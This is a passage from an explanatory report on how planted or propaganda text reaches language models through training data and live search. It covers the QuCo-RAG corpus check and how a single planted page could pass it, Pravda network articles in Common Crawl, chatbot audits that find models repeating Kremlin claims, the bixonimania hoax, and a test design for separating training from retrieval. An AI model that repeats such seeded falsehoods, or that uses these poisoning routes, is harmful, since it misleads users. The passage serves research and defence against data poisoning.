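QuCo-RAG, a system by Min and colleagues, decides when to search using counts from an open training corpus instead of the model's confidence. It searches before answering if the names in the question occur fewer than 1,000 times in the corpus on average. After the model writes each sentence, QuCo-RAG checks whether the names in each claim appear within 1,000 tokens of each other anywhere in the corpus.

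In one example, a model was asked to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It answered Anna Żuławski, but no passage in the corpus contained both her name and the director's, so QuCo-RAG searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. On this kind of question, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reached 41.7% accuracy with QuCo-RAG, compared with 29.7% with the best rival method.

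Min and colleagues examined 385 false sentences from wrong answers and found that the check had caught only 190 of them, or 49%. In 63% of the misses, the two names did appear together in the corpus, but with a different relationship from the one in the model's answer. Searching for the whole claim as a phrase raised the detection rate to 79% but required roughly 40% to 50% more searches.

The model had made these errors by itself. Suppose instead that the planted Ostrel page credits a famous designer who had nothing to do with the umbrella. If one copy of the page enters the corpus, the designer and the Ostrel appear together there, and the claim passes. The claim would also pass the phrase search if the model used the page's wording. Min and colleagues also tried requiring 20 passages, which improved accuracy slightly but led to more searches. Such a threshold would make planting harder,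 but many true claims about obscure products would also fail it.

Failing the check might not protect the shopper either, because the system responds to a failure by searching. In the main experiments it searched Wikipedia, but a search of the open web could return the planted page.

A count therefore measures how much text about a subject a model could have learned from, not how many people, if any, knew the fact. A count of zero is more informative than a positive one, because planting text can raise a count but can't lower it. A high count would mean more if the passages came from many unrelated sites and predated any reason to plant the claim, but the standard check doesn't include the passages' sources or dates.

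Using an open corpus such as OLMo-2's as a stand-in for another model's training data adds a further problem, because it could easily lack a planted page that a commercial developer had collected. The substitution works well for names, and it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B by 14.1 points over the best rival method. Min and colleagues attribute this to large overlaps between web corpora, but two corpora can both mention a name often and still share few pages.

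### Reading the training text a second time

Retrieval can improve a model's answers even when it returns only text the model has already trained on. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion weights and then let them search the datasets used for training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 60.6%, and the largest model's from 76.3% to 81.9%. Achieving the same improvement without retrieval would have required almost five times as much training computation on average, but only 2.9 times as much for the largest model.

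The smallest model had trained on only part of the collection, so some of the retrieved documents were new to it. Fang and colleagues therefore also tested it with retrieval limited to the exact text it had trained on. Its accuracy still reached 58.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on new documents.

The model had retained much of its training text poorly, and retrieving that text again made it usable. This makes the model's answers more faithful to the text but adds no independent source, so the model also repeats any mistakes in the text more reliably.

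The same would be true of the Ostrel. A model that had trained on the planted page but partly forgotten it might answer "titanium" only some of the time. With the page in its context, the model would probably give that answer almost every time, and more confidently, even though there is still only one page. Better recall does not change the likelihood ratio for a memory that simply repeats the page, which was calculated earlier as 1.

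Benchmarks tend to hide this difference because their answers are mostly true and often come from the same sources as the documents. More than 70% of the answers in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, are on Wikipedia. When Fang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B access to their datasets, which include Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.5% to 74.0%. Although this is strong evidence that retrieval helps a model find what Wikipedia contains, it doesn't show that a match between the model and Wikipedia confirms either of them.

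### Tracing an answer back to training text

If a developer publishes its training corpus, an engineer can search it directly for sources that the model's memory and retrieved documents share. Min and colleagues use Infini-gram, a search tool that counts how often any sequence of words occurs across trillions of tokens in milliseconds. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that follows. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the tool only has to find the first and the last. The index for the OLMo-2 corpus takes up about 28 terabytes, but anyone can query a public copy. A related tool, OLMoTrace, finds training documents that contain the same wording as a model's answer.

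To check the Ostrel page, the engineer would search for distinctive phrases from the page as well as from the model's answer. A short answer such as "titanium" matches far too many documents to identify a source. The results mean different things for open and closed models:

| Search of an open corpus | Open model trained on that corpus | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the page's wording | The model very probably trained on the page or a copy | The text was available to crawlers, so the developer may have it too |
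| Finds the claim in other words | The model may have learned the claim there, and the page may share its origin | The same, if the developer collected those passages |
| Finds nothing | The model probably did not train on an exact copy | Very little |

Even finding a passage in an open model's training data does not prove that the passage caused the answer, since the model may have learned the fact from other documents. The tools also search for exact wording, so they miss paraphrases and alternative names, such as "NYC" for "New York City" (an example from Min and colleagues). They could also miss copies of web pages that a developer has rewritten.

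Finding the retrieved page in an open corpus is a reason to discount a closed model's agreement with it, but failing to find the page is not a reason to trust that agreement. An engineer who needs a second opinion could instead ask an open model and search its corpus for the subject. If the corpus contains many older, unrelated pages that support the answer and no trace of the retrieved page, the open model's agreement is some evidence for the answer. For the Ostrel, the search would probably find almost nothing, and the engineer would know that the open model was guessing.

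## Campaigns and tests that reached search, training data or both

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish news in bulk. CheckFirst, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, counted 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages from June 2023 to 28 October 2026 (Nelly P., 2026, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*). By the end of that period, the sites were adding about 18,000 articles a day.

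The network republishes material from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram, and produces no original content. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

A model might therefore learn a false claim from a report by TASS, a Russian state news agency, and later find the same report on a Pravda site.

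### Pravda pages in training crawls

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides the clearest evidence about the training route. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language articles and found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It attributes the growth partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, which make the articles easy for crawlers to find.

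Links from other sites probably also help Pravda articles reach models. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found hundreds of English-language pages that link to Pravda articles. CheckFirst had earlier counted more than 1,900 such links in 44 language versions of Wikipedia. Since Common Crawl favours well-linked domains, even a page that links to a Pravda article to debunk it can help the site get crawled. A Wikipedia sentence based on a Pravda article could also reach a model through both training data and live search.

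Still, 40,000 articles is a small part of the network's output. The English-language site alone had published 2.4 million by October 2026, so Common Crawl probably held only a few per cent of them. If about 14% of the 40,000 passed the filters behind Dolma 3, the rate estimated earlier for English pages, about 5,600 would remain. In *Believe It or Not*, implanting a single false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the Pravda articles are spread over many stories.

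DFRLab could not check whether a model had memorized the network's articles. Its test required a large base model (one that continues text and has not yet been trained as a chatbot), and few are public. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The researchers therefore tested older material by giving the model the opening of a text and comparing its continuation with the original.

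| Text | What Common Crawl held | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures from 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| Articles from Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No match |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages with no article text, because a script loads it | No match |
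| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, which Glassbridge sites also carry | Readable text for press releases of this kind | The release, almost word for word |

The RT text was very probably in Llama's training data, because a long word-for-word match can't be a lucky guess. The model may have trained on another site's reprint of the article, though. The match also doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would assert the biolab story, because continuing an article is a different task from answering a question about it. The failure with Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret, because Meta may have filtered those pages out or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

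In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports far larger numbers. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network. He found nearly 2 million matches in 2024 alone, and 28,918 matches in Nemotron, a filtered training corpus from the chip company Nvidia.

These counts almost certainly include unrelated sites. Brandizzi found 879,992 matches for 2020, three years before the first articles in CheckFirst's archive. "Pravda" means "truth" and appears in the names of ordinary newspapers, including Ukrainska Pravda and Slovakia's Pravda. Ukrainian and Slovak together made up 68% of the matches. Nemotron's high-quality part had 15 times as many matches per million documents as its low-quality part, which would also be expected of newspapers. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the Common Crawl matches as hardcore propaganda,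 and he left out English. His search therefore doesn't establish how much of the network's text remains after filtering.

Developers can also filter propaganda out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, before training a model for 34 European languages. Tilde still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. The topic filter can remove copies on other sites, which a list of banned domains misses. Neither step affects what a search returns later.

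### What the chatbot audits measured

Most research on Pravda and chatbots looks at finished answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real response in the rest. The 33% figure became widely known, but it doesn't separate claims that came from training data from those that came from live search.

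A newer audit points more clearly to search. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), who work with NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined answers about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. Over ten weeks they put 54 questions in three languages to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. They analysed 18,263 answers, about 28 for each combination of question, language and assistant. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) adds a stricter count of only those sources that a hostile state owns.

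| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The rates measure exposure to these sources, not to falsehoods. The answers were generally factual, though they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations of hostile sources, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

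Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants retrieve sources. Exposure did not rise before the vote, as it might have if a campaign had targeted the election, and Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election had a similar problem, at 20.9%. The explanation is plausible, but an audit of citations could hardly have found another cause, because claims that a model learned in training do not come with links.

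Ordinary search engines have a similar language gap. For *SWARM* (2026), Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues ran searches about twenty pro-Kremlin narratives on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo in January 2024, and had people judge 2,183 of the resulting documents. Overall, 18% supported the narrative, but in Russian 36% did. About half the documents came from searches worded like the propaganda itself, so these rates don't describe everyday searches. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting documents, because many were on mainstream sites.

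The highest repetition rates come from subjects that other media barely cover. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71% of its 128, including answers that attributed the claim or warned about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers.

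One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude's answer repeated the Russian defence ministry's claim of 19 July, but noted that every report it could find came from Russian state media quoting the ministry.

The claim about Volnoye was only weeks old when the models repeated it in August, so they almost certainly found it through search. The same reasoning applies to a fake video that appeared on 20 October 2026 and accused US Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported on 2 November that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's falsehoods.

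The Global Disinformation Index also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 matched cases without the block and in only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have already learned them in training. The sample is too small to show whether the block affected the answers, but a larger test that also included answers without search could begin to separate these explanations.

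### Seeding or a lack of other sources

Researchers disagree about whether results like these show "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web with text meant for language models. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) argues that data voids explain the results better.

On 22 April 2025, researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support the falsehood. Most of the others warned about the claim, though about a third presented the Pravda site as one of several "conflicting reports".

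Alyukov and colleagues' main argument is that successful grooming would have affected answers on all subjects, whereas a shortage of other sources would affect only answers on obscure ones. Three prompts were about well-known false claims that major outlets had debunked. Ten were about obscure details, five of them from NewsGuard's own report. All 34 links came from the obscure prompts. If the type of prompt made no difference, the three prompts about well-known claims should have produced about eight.

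They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as false. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) reports that an informal retest of some NewsGuard prompts produced no Pravda links.

Riddle, an online journal about Russia, replies that the two sets of results do not conflict, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. A campaign can therefore work on obscure subjects and fail on famous ones. In *Talking points*, an investigation for ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) likewise writes that hostile states may attempt grooming by targeting data voids. On this view, campaigns exploit data voids, so finding a void doesn't rule out a campaign.

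The reply is right that the links are little evidence of whether the Pravda network targeted chatbots. Someone who deliberately flooded the web with obscure stories would produce Pravda links on obscure questions, but so would a network that copied state media with no thought of chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create a void artificially. Lawfare distinguishes by intent between stories that drift into AI answers after spreading widely and direct attempts to corrupt the systems, but an answer alone can't show which of these happened.

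The two sides also define grooming differently. As Alyukov and colleagues summarise it, NewsGuard's definition covers claims that enter through training data or a search index, but the hypothesis they test concerns training data. Their result is good evidence that Pravda had not broadly changed what these chatbots said by April 2025, which is unsurprising given that Common Crawl had only 37 of the English articles five months earlier. It is weak evidence about newer models. According to their appendix, each chatbot decided whether to search, so the 21 false answers could have come from training data or search.

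The Latvian results don't fully fit either account. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void should be least likely, and the Pravda network rarely appeared. The data-void explanation could still be partly right if those topics are well covered in Latvian but thinly covered in Russian. However, the results may also reflect how much Russian state media publish in Russian.

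### Tests with invented facts

Real propaganda is poorly suited to experiments because the same claims circulate on thousands of pages, whereas an invented fact has a known starting date and few sources.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine, her team began spreading it in early 2024 with two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. The papers were full of jokes. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The text also states that the whole paper is made up.

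Chatbots still picked up bixonimania, a disease Osmanovic Thunström had invented. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls describing symptoms such as pink eyelids to them. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and raised bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned her screen time. A peer-reviewed article later cited one of her papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. A reader who found both would seem to have two sources for the disease, but the article had taken it from her paper.

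Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl and training, but the evidence for that is thin. She says she noticed "immediately" that the blogs and preprints had been picked up, which suggests live search, because training and releasing a model takes months. She also mentions that chatbots connect to the internet and use real-time information. She doesn't report asking the question with search turned off, so the experiment shows that planted text reached the answers, but not whether it did so through training or search.

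The jokes would not necessarily have stopped a model from learning about the disease in training. *Believe It or Not* tested training documents labelled as synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. The labels weakened the effect of training only for outrageous claims. Training on the labelled documents still changed the models' output about more plausible claims, and a skin condition caused by screens is fairly plausible.

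The hot-dog page by BBC reporter Thomas Germain is easier to classify, because its claim appeared in chatbots' answers within a day, too soon to have come from training. A test today would be harder to interpret, because his story has since appeared in several well-known publications and a newer model may have learned about it from those.

### Asking again with search turned off

When a claim is very new, its timing can rule out training data as the source. For an older claim, researchers can separate training from search by comparing a model trained before the page appeared with one trained afterwards, and questioning both with search on and off.

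| | Older model, trained before the page | Newer model, trained after the page |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | Can only guess | Can guess, or remember the page or its copies |
| Search on | Can guess, or find the page | Can guess, remember the page or find it |

With search off, the older model's answers give the rate of lucky guesses. If the newer model gives the planted answer much more often, it may have learned it in training, but it may also just guess differently. A set of control claims takes care of this. These are similar invented claims that the researchers never publish. Let N and O be the rates at which the newer and older models give the planted answers with search off, and let N_c and O_c be the same rates for the control claims. Then:

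effect of training = (N − O) − (N_c − O_c)

Suppose a researcher plants 100 claims like the Ostrel's titanium frame. Without search, the older model gives 4% of the planted answers and the newer one gives 19%, a rise of 15 percentage points. The controls rise by 2 points, from 4% to 6%, so the effect of training is 13 points. If the older model gives 70% of the planted answers once it can search, live search adds 66 points. The researcher could then take each planted answer that the newer model gives without search and check whether a search returns the planted page or a copy of it. If it does, the same source would reach the model twice, through training and through search.

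It is hard to make sure that search is off. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude sometimes searched without citing any sources, so an answer with no links may still have come from the web. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an open model on their own computer without an internet connection.

A test question must not give the answer away. "Did Russia take control of Volnoye?" encourages a yes, and a model may invent a definition for "bixonimania" even if the word was not in its training data or search results. Better questions describe the symptoms or ask for details that appear only in the planted papers.

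Scoring also needs care, because a model may keep only part of a story. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts that gave an inflated number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The models kept stating that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated number. A test that checked only for the number would have missed the claim about arrests.

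It is also unsafe to let a model judge whether it learned something in training. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers needed false claims about events that GPT-4o-mini had not trained on. They asked the model what it knew about 20 events and dropped 12 that it knew reliably. For 800 false claims about the other eight, they asked whether its verdict came from specific facts, general knowledge, a familiar conspiracy pattern or nothing in particular. This is a sensible first screen, but it depends entirely on the model's reports. A model that had absorbed a planted claim could easily describe it as general knowledge.

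Llama 3.1 would be a good older model for testing bixonimania, because its training data ends just before the first posts about the disease in early 2024. The newer model should date from before the hoax became news. Later models may have learned from the news coverage that the disease is fake, and would then reject it even if the planted papers had reached them.

DFRLab's work on Llama already covers half of this test, since the model was continuing text from memory. Llama reproduced a 2023 RT article almost word for word, so there is little need to use an older model to measure how much could be guessed. RT has also appeared in live search. In the Global Disinformation Index's audit, Claude read pages from Russian state outlets including RT or Sputnik. The two findings suggest that one publisher can reach models through both training data and search, but they involve different models, and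 Claude was not shown to have read the 2023 article.

The Pravda network is unusually well suited to testing whether the same articles reach both training data and live search. Common Crawl holds about 40,000 of its English articles and lacks most of the others, so the missing ones could serve as controls, provided that the same text isn't in the archive under another address. Llama 3.1 could again be the older model, and any open base model trained on crawls from late 2025 or after could be the newer one. Researchers could give both models the openings of archived and missing articles, then search the live web for the articles that only the newer model completes. Nobody appears to have published such a test.
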